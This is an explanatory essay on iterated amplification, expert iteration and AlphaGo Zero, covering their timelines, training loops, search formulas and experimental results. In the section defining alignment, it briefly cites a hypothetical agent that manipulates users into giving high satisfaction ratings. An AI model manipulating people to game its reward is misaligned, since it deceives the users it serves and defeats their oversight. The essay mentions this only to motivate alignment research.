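# Iterated amplification and expert iteration: parallel inventions, and what alignment theory added

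## The shared training loop and when each version appeared

Iterated amplification and expert iteration both repeatedly train an AI system to imitate a slower, stronger version of itself. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, proposed iterated amplification in online essays from 2016 onwards. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber of University College London published expert iteration (ExIt) in 2017 to train programs to play board games. That year DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published AlphaGo Zero, which used almost the same procedure to become superhuman at the board game Go without learning from human games.

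A human Go player can run the loop by hand. Say she studies a difficult position for an hour, trying moves and working out the likely replies to find their flaws, and ends with a move she would never have picked at first sight. After a few hundred such hours, she sees moves of that kind at a glance. Her next hour of study is then more productive than the first, because she no longer spends time on hopeless candidates. She finds still better moves, and she can learn to see those at a glance too.

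Anthony and his co-authors used nearly this picture to explain ExIt. In their blog post *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, they compare the slow, strong half of the system to a chess player with plenty of time on her clock, and the fast half to one playing blitz. They give as their motivation dual-process theory from psychology, which divides thought into quick intuition and slow, deliberate reasoning.

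### The terms

A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps a situation or question to an action or answer. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, write it $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The Go player's first glance is a policy. *Amplification* is any procedure that uses a policy many times, or with added computation, to give better answers than one call to it gives. Her hour of study is an amplification of her glance. *Distillation* is training a fast policy to reproduce the output of a slower and stronger system, or to score well by that system's judgment. Writing $\pi_n$ for the policy after $n$ rounds, the amplify-and-distill loop is

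$$\pi_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(\pi_n)).$$

The methods differ mostly in what they use for "Amplify". ExIt and AlphaGo Zero use tree search. As Quanta Magazine (2017) described it, AlphaGo Zero considers its possible moves from the current board, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on down a branching tree. The technique, Monte Carlo tree search, explores the branches selectively and picks a move from the statistics it gathers. The network guides the search, and the search results become the network's training data.

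In Christiano's version, a person does the amplifying with help from the model. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. The simplest form of the method repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano imagined a policy that runs in one second and an amplified version that may take a day. A system that needs a day for every question is of little practical use, so the distillation step tries to produce answers of the same quality in one second.

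Anthony and his co-authors point out that the gap between the fast policy and its amplified version limits what the next policy can learn in one round, while the quality of the imitation determines how close it comes to that limit. If amplification adds nothing, the loop stalls, and the same is true of iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, assume that several copies of a model, perhaps coordinated by a human, can solve problems better than one copy can.

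Two more terms help distinguish the methods. An *external objective* is a measure of success that doesn't depend on the trained model or its overseers. Go has one because its rules determine who won, regardless of what anyone thinks of the play. Economic policy has no measure as convenient. A person might judge a policy by economic growth over several years, but Christiano and his co-authors observe that such long-term feedback is very slow to learn from.

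A system is *aligned* if it is trying to do what its users want, regardless of how capable it is. Christiano and his co-authors describe an agent that learns to maximize its users' reported satisfaction and manipulates them into giving high ratings. Making that agent more capable would make it worse for its users.

### What would count as a contribution

Alignment theory, the conceptual work on how to make powerful AI aligned, has mostly taken the form of essays and forum posts. If people who wanted to win board games built the same loop for their own reasons, what did the essays add? There are three possibilities. Alignment theory may have had the idea first. Its version may differ in substance from the game-playing version, so that a reader of the Go papers would still be missing something. Or it may have changed what people went on to build. One of these can be true without the others.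 An essay can be first and change nothing because nobody who builds systems reads it, and a later version can solve a problem that didn't arise in the earlier ones.

One view is that machine learning would have arrived at the method anyway, since two groups of game researchers developed it without any apparent help from alignment theory. Christiano and colleagues argue that alignment theory addressed a different problem, which was how to run the loop when no external objective guides it. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that the comparison with AlphaGo is misleading, because researchers understand how tree search improves play, whereas a system made of aligned parts may not be aligned as a whole.

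### The chronology

Priority is the easiest of these claims to check, because most of the documents carry dates.

- 23 February 2016: Christiano posted an essay on a training scheme he called ALBA, in which steps named "Amplification" and "Distillation" already alternate.
- 2 October 2016: Christiano posted *Capability amplification*. The copy on the forum LessWrong, under his username paulfchristiano, is a repost of 20 January 2019, and its last lines give the original date.
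- 7 April 2017: DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper. The date comes from David Silver, its first author, who gave it in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit.
- 24 May 2017: Anthony, Tian and Barber put this date on the title page of the first ExIt preprint.
- 18 October 2017: Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on DeepMind's website. The paper itself, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, carries the date 19 October in the journal *Nature*.
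- 19 October 2017: Christiano posted *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, in which he matched DeepMind's loop to his own, part by part.
- Later in 2017: Anthony, Tian and Barber published the final ExIt paper at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference of the time.
- October 2018: Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei released their paper on iterated amplification, based on work done at OpenAI, with experiments on small algorithmic problems.

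### What the dates settle

Christiano wrote the bare idea down first. His ALBA essay came more than thirteen months before DeepMind's submission and fifteen months before the ExIt preprint. The essay of October 2016 also lays out the whole sequence: begin with a trivial policy that outputs nothing, amplify it, use the result to define a reward, train a better agent on that reward, amplify the new agent, and repeat. (The training step in this sketch runs on reward. The ExIt apprentice learns by imitation instead, and the 2018 paper also uses imitation, though its authors mention reward as an alternative.)

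Christiano's earlier sketch was only an outline. He called it "very informal" and warned that carrying it out would mean solving many technical difficulties. The game researchers were the first to produce a working algorithm. Their ExIt preprint presented pseudocode and trained networks that played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Christiano and his co-authors published their experiments seventeen months later.

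The order is more complicated between the two game-playing groups. In the final version of their paper, Anthony and colleagues call AlphaGo Zero "an independently developed version of ExIt". According to a footnote, their original version, which used only policy networks, came out after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it was published. They had also developed value networks, which estimate who is winning, before the AlphaGo Zero paper came out, but they published them afterwards, so DeepMind was first to publish the loop with a value network.

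The claim of independence is credible. It comes from the group whose version was public first, which could have gained by hinting that DeepMind had borrowed from it. It also fits what DeepMind said. When Anthony brought up his paper in the Reddit session, Silver answered that he did not believe it had been published by the time of the April submission, and agreed that it was quite similar to the policy component of AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm. Anthony called the two "almost the same algorithm". The preprint appeared nearly seven weeks after the submission, so DeepMind cannot have taken the loop from it. The claim is only that the groups worked independently of each other. Both built on the original AlphaGo of 2016 and on older work in machine learning.

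The dates do not show whether either group drew on Christiano's work. When DeepMind submitted its paper, the ALBA essay had been online for over a year and *Capability amplification* for about six months, so its researchers could have read both. Either group could also have learned of the ideas from a conversation or a talk, which would have left no date. The limited evidence suggests that ExIt, at least, did not draw on his work. The conference paper has 21 references, none of them to Christiano, and its authors trace their method to psychology and earlier research on imitation learning. This evidence is weak, because a paper on Hex had little reason to cite an essay on alignment even if one of its authors had read it.

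Shared vocabulary does not help either. Anthony and his co-authors speak of "bootstrapping" the apprentice to strengthen the expert. Christiano once used "bootstrapping" as a name for amplification, but dropped it because people used the word for so many other things.

Christiano ended *Capability amplification* by judging the problem less tractable than others he had outlined and unlikely to be a good direction for machine-learning researchers interested in alignment. He recommended it to researchers with a philosophical bent. A year later, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he thought that designing an amplification step that preserves alignment was a tractable problem, that researchers could study it with existing machine learning, and that they could build a candidate solution directly into AlphaGo Zero's architecture. DeepMind's result may have changed his mind, but he does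 not say so, and he could have had other reasons by then.

There is written evidence of influence in the other direction, from games to alignment theory. One day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Christiano presented it in a post as a proof of concept for his strategy, without mentioning ExIt. In the comments, he agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this had partly motivated his own experiments. A year later, Christiano and colleagues cited both ExIt and AlphaGo Zero and described their method as very similar to them.

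## How expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero learn

ExIt has two players, an apprentice and an expert. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. The expert is a tree search that uses the apprentice's preferences to decide which moves to examine. Anthony and colleagues write $\hat{\pi}_i$ for the apprentice after round $i$ and $\pi^*_i$ for the expert that uses it. Their algorithm starts with some initial apprentice $\hat{\pi}_0$, builds the expert $\pi^*_0$ around it, and then repeats four steps:

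1. The apprentice $\hat{\pi}_{i-1}$ plays games against itself, and the program collects a set of positions $S_i$ from them.
2. The expert $\pi^*_{i-1}$ searches from each position in $S_i$. Each position, paired with the result of its search, becomes one training example in the dataset $D_i$.
3. A new apprentice $\hat{\pi}_i$ learns to predict the search results in $D_i$.
4. The program builds a new expert $\pi^*_i$, which is the same search with the new apprentice guiding it.

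The search is the amplification step and the training is the distillation step. Search takes most of the running time because it is orders of magnitude slower than the network evaluations in training. Many machines can share this work, since each position is a separate problem.

The apprentice plays the sampling games because it is fast and because it reaches the positions where it will later need a good move. The program keeps only one position per game, since positions from the same game are too similar to count as separate examples.

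In the version that worked best, each apprentice trains on the expert's moves from all rounds so far. Without the expert-improvement step, this version would be DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm in which the expert never changes. An apprentice can become about as good as a fixed expert, but then has little left to learn from it.

### How the search chooses moves

In the Hex experiments, the expert runs 10,000 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree of positions that earlier simulations have built. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the expert adds that position and plays random moves until one side wins, which is called a *rollout*. The expert then updates its statistics for every move on the path through the tree. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has explored most.

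A search that always followed the moves with the best record would ignore a good move that lost its first rollout by bad luck. One that tried every move equally often would waste most of its simulations. The usual compromise is the formula for *upper confidence bounds for trees* (UCT). At each position $s$ in the tree, the simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(s,a) = \bar{r} + c_b\sqrt{\log n(s) \,/\, n(s,a)}.$$

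Here $\bar{r}$ is the move's average result so far, $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, and $n(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that went through the move. The square root is larger for moves with few visits, and the constant $c_b$ sets its weight.

Say a search has tried move A 60 times and won 36 of those simulations, and has tried move B 8 times and won 4. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and take $c_b = 0.25$, the value that Anthony and colleagues used for search without a network. Move A scores 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.67 and move B scores 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68, so the next simulation tries B in spite of its worse record. (Their full formula also averages in a quicker and cruder estimate, which gives a move credit whenever it turns up later in a simulation.)

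Plain UCT has no information about a move until a simulation tries it. The ExIt expert adds a bonus in proportion to the apprentice's probability for the move:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \text{UCT}(s,a) + \frac{w_a\,\hat{\pi}(a|s)}{1+n(s,a)}.$$

The weight $w_a$ was 100 in the experiments. If the apprentice gives a move a probability of 0.5, the bonus is 50 before the first visit, far more than any win rate. After 99 visits it is 0.5, and after 4,999 visits it is 0.01. The apprentice therefore determines which moves the search tries first, but simulation results can override it, which is why it can learn from the expert.

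### What the apprentice copies

After a search, the program could record only the move $a^*$ that the search chose. Anthony and colleagues call this a chosen-action target (CAT). The network's loss at position $s$, which training tries to make small, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = -\log \pi(a^*|s).$$

Their alternative, the tree-policy target (TPT), uses the share of simulations that went to each move, $q_a = n(s,a)/n(s)$:

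$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} = -\sum_a q_a \log \pi(a|s).$$

Suppose 5,100 of the 10,000 simulations went through one move and 4,900 through another. The chosen-action target treats the second move as no better than one that loses the game. The tree-policy target instead gives the two moves probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The penalty for confusing them is then small, so training puts more weight on positions where the choice matters. The next expert also needs sensible probabilities for moves that the current expert never played, because the bonus term uses the probabilities of all moves.

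Anthony and colleagues trained one network of each kind on 100,000 positions. The two networks predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for CAT and 47.7% for TPT, but the TPT network played better, by 50 ± 13 Elo points. A 50-point Elo lead means winning about 57% of games, and a 200-point lead about 75%.

Three more batches of 100,000 positions added another 120 Elo. The final network, playing without any search, won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from, so distillation lost almost none of the search's playing strength. Distillation had worked less well in other researchers' earlier work on Atari games, where a network trained on 800,000 tree-search moves still fell well short of the search.

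### The results on Hex

All of these experiments used a 9×9 board. Search guided by the best imitation network beat plain search in 97% of games, which gave the apprentice a much stronger expert to imitate. Consulting the network made the search half as fast, but this mattered little, since doubling the number of simulations in plain search produced a win rate of only 56%.

Anthony and colleagues compared ExIt with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE, which had improved the original AlphaGo's policy network. REINFORCE plays whole games, then makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. Both methods started from the same network, and neither used a value network. Averaged over five training runs, ExIt learned stronger policies than REINFORCE with fewer network evaluations. It improved in every round and varied little between runs. Anthony and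 colleagues attribute this stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move it recommends, so the apprentice doesn't merely learn to beat its current opponent.

Winning a game is also poor evidence about any single move in it, because the winner may have played several bad ones. AlphaGo's tree search avoids this problem by suggesting a move at every turn, and Silver and colleagues say these moves are usually much stronger than the network's. Dwarkesh Patel slightly overstated this when he said, introducing a 2026 interview with the researcher Eric Jang on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that the search suggests a "strictly better action" at every move.

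In the longest Hex run, the team added a value network after collecting about 550,000 positions, and the search averaged its estimates with the rollout results. The run then produced about 7.4 million more expert moves. Both the apprentice and the expert became much stronger than in a comparison run that continued for the same time without the value network. By then, apprentices playing without search comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training.

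The final test was against MoHex, versions of which had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. MoHex uses hand-written routines, including a theorem prover that rules out inferior moves, while ExIt had only the rules of the game. With 10,000 simulations per move, or about 0.3 seconds, ExIt won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0 with the same number of simulations. It won 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000 simulations, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and an endgame solver running in parallel.

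An earlier draft of the ExIt paper misidentified the opponent, MoHex 1.0, as MoHex 2.0, a mistake that Anthony and colleagues traced to out-of-date documentation. MoHex 2.0 is about 250 Elo stronger on an 11×11 board, and the gap is usually slightly smaller on smaller boards. Anthony and colleagues therefore claim only that ExIt is competitive with the best search programs, and leave open whether it would do as well on the larger boards used in tournaments.

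A version of ExIt that Anthony (2019) developed at OpenAI beat MoHex 2.0 on the 9×9 board. Its expert plays simulated games from the current position and uses reinforcement learning during the search to improve the policy that plays them, without building a search tree. Other procedures that improve on the apprentice can therefore replace tree search in the loop.

### AlphaGo Zero

A NeurIPS reviewer of the ExIt paper could not see a major distinction between the method and AlphaGo, since both use Monte Carlo tree search. The methods differ in when they search. DeepMind's 2016 AlphaGo trained its networks on human games and on self-play without search, and used tree search only when playing matches. ExIt also searches during training, as does AlphaGo Zero.

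AlphaGo Zero has a single network, $f_\theta$, whose weights $\theta$ start random. For a board position $s$, it gives two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ contains a probability for each move, and $v$ predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before every move of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$. $Q$ is the average forecast over the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, and

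$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is its number of visits, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that controls exploration. As in ExIt, the network's preference counts most for moves with few visits. The search then converts the visit counts into probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program picks its move from them. When the game is over, the program labels each position with $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The network trains on the loss

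$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The squared difference is small when the forecast is close to the result. The term with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is ExIt's tree-policy loss, which falls as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The remaining term penalizes large weights to prevent overfitting.

Silver and colleagues describe the procedure as a form of policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and using that estimate to improve it. They call the search a "policy improvement operator" because it takes the network's move probabilities and returns better ones. Iterated amplification calls this step amplification. They also play whole games with the search and record who won, and they call this a "policy evaluation operator" because the results show how well the improved policy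 does from each position.

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The resulting program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that in 2016 had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The time limits were the same as in the Lee Sedol match. A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. Its program won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss.

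For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted the moves of human professionals better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play.

After the 40-day run, the complete program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The raw network, which simply played the move with the highest probability in $\mathbf{p}$, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. The gap of 2,130 points measures how much better the program plays with search than without it, and the training loop uses this advantage to improve the network. The gap during training was probably smaller, because the rating games allowed five seconds per move and the training searches took 0.4 seconds. Even so, training the network to imitate the search over 29 million games did not close the gap.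 In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano explains that the search improves as $\mathbf{p}$ does, so the target $\mathbf{p}$ is trained to match keeps changing.

The main differences between the two implementations are as follows.

| | ExIt on Hex | AlphaGo Zero on Go |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 9×9 | 19×19 |
| Simulations per move | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| How the search judges a new position | Rollout, later averaged with a value network | Value output of the network |
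| What the value estimate learns from | Results of games the apprentice plays without search | Results of games with search |
| Test before a new expert takes over | None | Must win more than 55% of 400 games |
| Starting point | Imitation of plain tree search | Random weights |

Anthony and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero also used about 100,000 times as much computation in training. Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that by 2020 KataGo, David Wu's open-source program, had cut the computation needed to train a strong Go program from scratch about fortyfold.

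### How finished games correct the network

AlphaGo Zero's search relies on $v$, which can be wrong. Suppose White's group of stones in a corner has only one eye, an empty point that the group surrounds. A group with two eyes is safe, but Black can capture a group with one eye by surrounding it and then filling the eye. White can either make a second eye now or play a bigger move elsewhere.

Early in training, the network evaluates positions as if the group were already safe. With all values given from White's side, it assigns +0.6 to the position after White plays elsewhere and +0.3 to the position after White makes the second eye. The search selects the move with the higher value, so White plays elsewhere. Black then captures the group, and White loses on the final count. Under the rules, $z = -1$ whatever the network predicted, so the squared error for the position after the move elsewhere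 is $(-1-0.6)^2 = 2.56$.

If White loses nine out of ten games from positions like this one, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is the average result, $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$. Training moves $v$ towards that number. In later searches, simulations in which White ignores the corner return about −0.8, while those in which White makes the second eye still return about +0.3. The search therefore spends most of its visits on the second eye, and training raises the probability that $\mathbf{p}$ gives that move before any search.

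Finished games provide this correction from the first round. As Charlie Steiner pointed out in a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, someone wins a game of Go even if both players move at random.

The correction happens only if Black attacks. If the same error keeps Black away from the corner, White wins the game and $z = +1$ reinforces the mistake. The result of a game between these two players may differ from the result of perfect play. AlphaGo Zero reduces the risk by adding random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search may try even moves that look bad. Some gaps in its knowledge still lasted a long time. Human players learn early on about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training.

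Silver and colleagues also had to keep the network's forecasts from replacing real results. To save computation, the program resigns when its own estimate of its chances falls below a threshold, so the label on a resigned game depends on that estimate. They therefore played 10% of games to the end with resignation disabled. They used these games to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and set the threshold to keep that figure below 5%.

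### The search plays no rollouts

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* mistakenly describes the amplification step as tree search plus "using a rollout to see who wins". AlphaGo Zero's search has no rollouts. When a simulation reaches a new position, the search uses the network's evaluation, $v$, where an older program would have played a quick game to the end. Silver and Hassabis listed the lack of rollouts among the differences from earlier versions when they announced the program.

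His wording would fit ExIt and the original AlphaGo, whose search combined a value network with rollouts. He may have been thinking of the self-play games, which do produce a winner, but those games supply training data for $v$ and are not part of the search that chooses a move.

The analogy between the two loops still holds after this correction, but the external objective enters at a different point. With rollouts, every simulation ends in a finished game, even if the moves at the end are random. In AlphaGo Zero, the rules determine the score only for the few simulations that reach the end of the game, and the network estimates the value of the others. The results of finished games affect those estimates only later, when the network trains on those results.

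## How iterated amplification learns

Iterated amplification gets its training data from a human, H, rather than from finished games. H breaks a hard question into easier ones, gets answers to those from the model, X, and combines them. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers. The whole job may be too much for anyone, but a person can divide it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways these might interact. A person can also do very small pieces of it, such as judging whether one line in a log file is suspicious. The method assumes that people can do both, and uses these abilities to train a model on the tasks in between.

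### The human, the model and the predictor

Christiano and colleagues write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the combined system of H and several copies of X. Given a question $Q$, H asks a subquestion $Q_1$ and X returns an answer $A_1$. H reads it, asks the next subquestion, and continues for a fixed number of steps $k$. Then H gives the final answer $A$. The program stores the whole exchange as a transcript:

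$$\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A).$$

X needs far more examples than a person could produce this way. A second network, $H'$, therefore learns to imitate H. It predicts which subquestion H would ask next and what final answer H would give after seeing the subanswers. Most of the training data then come from $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$, which needs no human time. Christiano and colleagues expected $H'$ to need much less data than X, because it only has to learn how to break questions into subquestions and combine the subanswers.

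Four processes run in parallel:

1. The program samples a question from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ answers it, and the program stores the transcript.
2. $H'$ trains to predict H's subquestions and final answers in those transcripts.
3. The program samples more questions, $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$ answers them, and the program stores each question with its answer.
4. X trains to give the same answers directly, without asking subquestions.

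The third process is the amplification step and the fourth is the distillation step. X corresponds to the apprentice in ExIt, and $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$ corresponds to the tree search. ExIt has no counterpart to $H'$ because its search is already a program. The first two processes have to continue throughout training because H responds to X's subanswers, which change as X improves. If $H'$ were trained only with X's nonsensical early subanswers, it would not learn to predict what H does with good ones.

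X starts out answering at random, so H's first subquestions mostly get useless replies. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X learns too. At each stage the combined system is somewhat better than X alone, and X "chases this moving target", as the paper puts it.

The advantage at each stage can be small. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that are hard to divide among people working at the same time. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge team of copies of H, and Christiano hopes that it stays aligned along the way. (His name for the idealized, unlimited version of such a team is HCH.)

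Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compare the human's two contributions to the parts of a recursive algorithm. Answers to the easiest questions are the base case, and demonstrations of how to break a question into easier ones are the recursive step. Like OpenAI in its announcement, they describe training in stages, with both parts in place before the loop begins. This is easier to follow, but they note that the stages overlap in practice.

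### A question about a permutation

One of the tasks in the 2018 paper is small enough to work by hand. A permutation $\sigma$ sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. Take the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1, so that $\sigma(1) = 2$ and $\sigma(5) = 1$. The power $\sigma^k(x)$ is the element $k$ steps on from $x$. H answers questions about powers with two rules:

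$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

To find $\sigma^5(1)$, H uses the second rule with $k = 2$:

1. H asks X for $\sigma^2(1)$, and X answers 3.
2. H asks X for $\sigma^2(3)$, and X answers 5.
3. H looks up $\sigma(5)$, which is 1.

The final answer, 1, is correct because five steps around a cycle of five lead back to the start. X then trains to give this answer directly.

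The last step is a single application of the permutation, such as $\sigma(5)$, which Christiano and colleagues call a *primitive question*. The program always answers it correctly from the permutation itself, without using X. Second and third powers need only primitive questions, so H can answer them while X's answers are still unreliable. Once X has learned those, H can answer questions about powers 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63.

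Without X, the rules would save no work. To find a 63rd power, H would have to keep splitting the question until it had made 63 look-ups, as many as applying the permutation one step at a time. If X can already find the 31st power, H needs two subquestions and one look-up.

### What happens to a wrong answer

Suppose X answers 4 instead of 3 to the first subquestion. H then asks for $\sigma^2(4)$, X correctly answers 1, and H looks up $\sigma(1)$ to get the final answer, 2. Nothing in the transcript looks wrong, because H has followed the rule at every step and 2 is an element of the permutation. The program adds the pair to the training data, and X trains to answer 2.

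If X learns this answer, the error spreads to higher powers. To find $\sigma^{10}(1)$, H asks for $\sigma^5(1)$ and gets 2, then asks for $\sigma^5(2)$ and correctly gets 2 again. H therefore answers 2, but the right answer is 1.

In AlphaGo Zero, lost games can correct a wrong estimate, but here there is no result that could contradict the 2. A correction has to come from the easier questions. The program also samples $\sigma^2(1)$ as a question in its own right, and H answers it with two look-ups, which give 3. Once X has learned this, $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$ gets the fifth power right too. The program trains on each stored pair about ten times and then discards it, so the old wrong answers eventually disappear from the data. (In the experiments, the program draws a new random permutation for each set of questions, and X has to learn how to trace steps through any of them. Faults in how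 it does this spread in the same way, and H's look-ups correct them in the same way.)

This correction works only if H's rules are right. If H always forgets the extra step for odd powers, third powers come out as second powers, and every power from 4 to 7 comes out as the fourth. X would learn to answer 5 when asked for $\sigma^5(1)$, which would match its training data perfectly. The mistake is obvious here because the fifth power is defined independently of H. Christiano and colleagues say that for the questions the method is meant for, what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how the human combines the subanswers.

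OpenAI said that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification builds one up from scratch. "From scratch" is a slight exaggeration, because every primitive question in these experiments gets a true answer. Without those answers, nothing would correct X's errors on the easiest questions.

### The five tasks

Each task gives X a large *context*, such as a permutation or a graph, and asks questions about it. X reads the whole context as a list of facts, while H and $H'$ see only the questions and answers. Christiano and colleagues had in mind contexts too long for a person to read in full, such as a hundred-page design document. Asking many questions about each context also made training about ten times as fast, because X could reuse the work of reading it.

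In these experiments, a hand-written program called the decomposer replaced the human, H. Christiano and colleagues tried to query it as little as possible. The last column of the table gives the total number of queries to the decomposer during training.

| Task | Question | How the decomposer splits it | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do $k$ steps from $x$ lead? | Take half the steps, then half again, and one more if $k$ is odd | 7,000 |
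| Sequential assignments | What is the value of $x$, if $x = f(y, z)$? | Find $y$, find $z$, look up $f(y, z)$ | 6,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the tree that contains vertex $x$? | Find a vertex on the way to the labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$ in a directed graph? | Find the first vertex on the way, ask for the distance from there, add 1 | 24,000 |
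| Wildcard search | What is the sum of $f$ over all inputs that match $0{*}{*}1{*}{*}$? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The shortest-path decomposition is more complicated than its entry in the table. To find the first vertex on the way from $x$ to $y$, the decomposer gets one candidate from X and a second either from X or by picking a random neighbour of $x$. If both are adjacent to $x$, it queries X for their distances from $y$ and keeps the closer one. (The paper's appendix has the distance from one of the candidates instead of from $y$, which must be a slip.) This is closer to a one-step search than to splitting a problem into parts. The random neighbours can lead X to routes it would not have proposed, much as the noise in AlphaGo Zero's search leads to moves that look bad at first.

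This decomposition also checks X's answers. If X gives a first vertex that isn't adjacent to $x$, the decomposer returns a question mark instead of a distance. These checks catch answers that contradict the graph or each other, but they can miss a wrong distance that is consistent with X's other answers.

Every task has a size, such as the number of elements in the permutation or vertices in the graph. Training began at size 8 and went up to 64. The program raised the size whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its dataset. This test doesn't require the true answers, because the dataset contains whatever $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$ produced, so an X that had learned from the faulty rule for odd powers could also pass.

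### The results

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained models by supervised learning on the true answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks and needed, at worst, modestly more training steps than supervised learning. The researchers had not expected it to do better than supervised learning, and aimed to come close without the true answers to the questions X was learning.

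Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, at least 400 times as many as the 6,000 to 24,000 queries the decomposer answered. The two counts measure different things, because the decomposer's response shows how to handle a question and a labelled example gives its answer. X still trained on a very large number of answers, but $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$ produced them automatically. Needing fewer demonstrations than labels matters a great deal if paid experts have to supply them. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, because imitating a human might take a high-quality language model.

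Training took about twice as much computation per question as it would have if the answers had already existed. $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$ calls X and $H'$ between 3 and 10 times to produce one answer, and X then trains on that answer about ten times, so producing an answer takes about as much computation as learning from it. A separate worker generated the answers in parallel with training, so the elapsed time did not increase.

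For permutation powering, the paper also plots accuracy at each depth of recursion. The combined system, $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$, quickly approached 100% accuracy on second and third powers, since these don't depend on X. At every depth, X was less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. The combined system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level below, because it needs several correct subanswers to produce one correct answer.

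These small losses can add up. Suppose that X miscopies 1% of answers at each level and that any wrong subanswer makes the final answer wrong. X then gets 99% of second and third powers right. For powers 4 to 7, both subanswers must be right and X must copy the result correctly, so its accuracy is $0.99^3$, or 97%. At the fifth level, powers 32 to 63, it is $0.99^{31}$, or about 73%. X therefore has to become very accurate on the easy questions before it can answer the hardest ones correctly. Longer training helps as long as the easy answers keep improving.

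Distillation may also remove some errors. Richard Möhn, who adapted the paper's code, deliberately added failures to the overseer of a very small model. He reports in *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* that the model became more reliable than the overseer that trained it. A likely explanation is that random failures follow no pattern, so a network learns the usual answer more easily than the exceptions. X would still copy a consistent mistake, such as forgetting the extra step for odd powers, because it could learn the pattern. Möhn says that experiments on this scale do not yield many insights.

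### Keeping the training stable

X learns from answers that it helped to produce, so every change in X also changes its training data. A bad update can make the subanswers worse, which worsens the training data and leads to more bad updates. AlphaGo Zero guarded against bad updates by testing each new network in games against the current one. Iterated amplification has no equivalent test because it lacks an outside measure of success.

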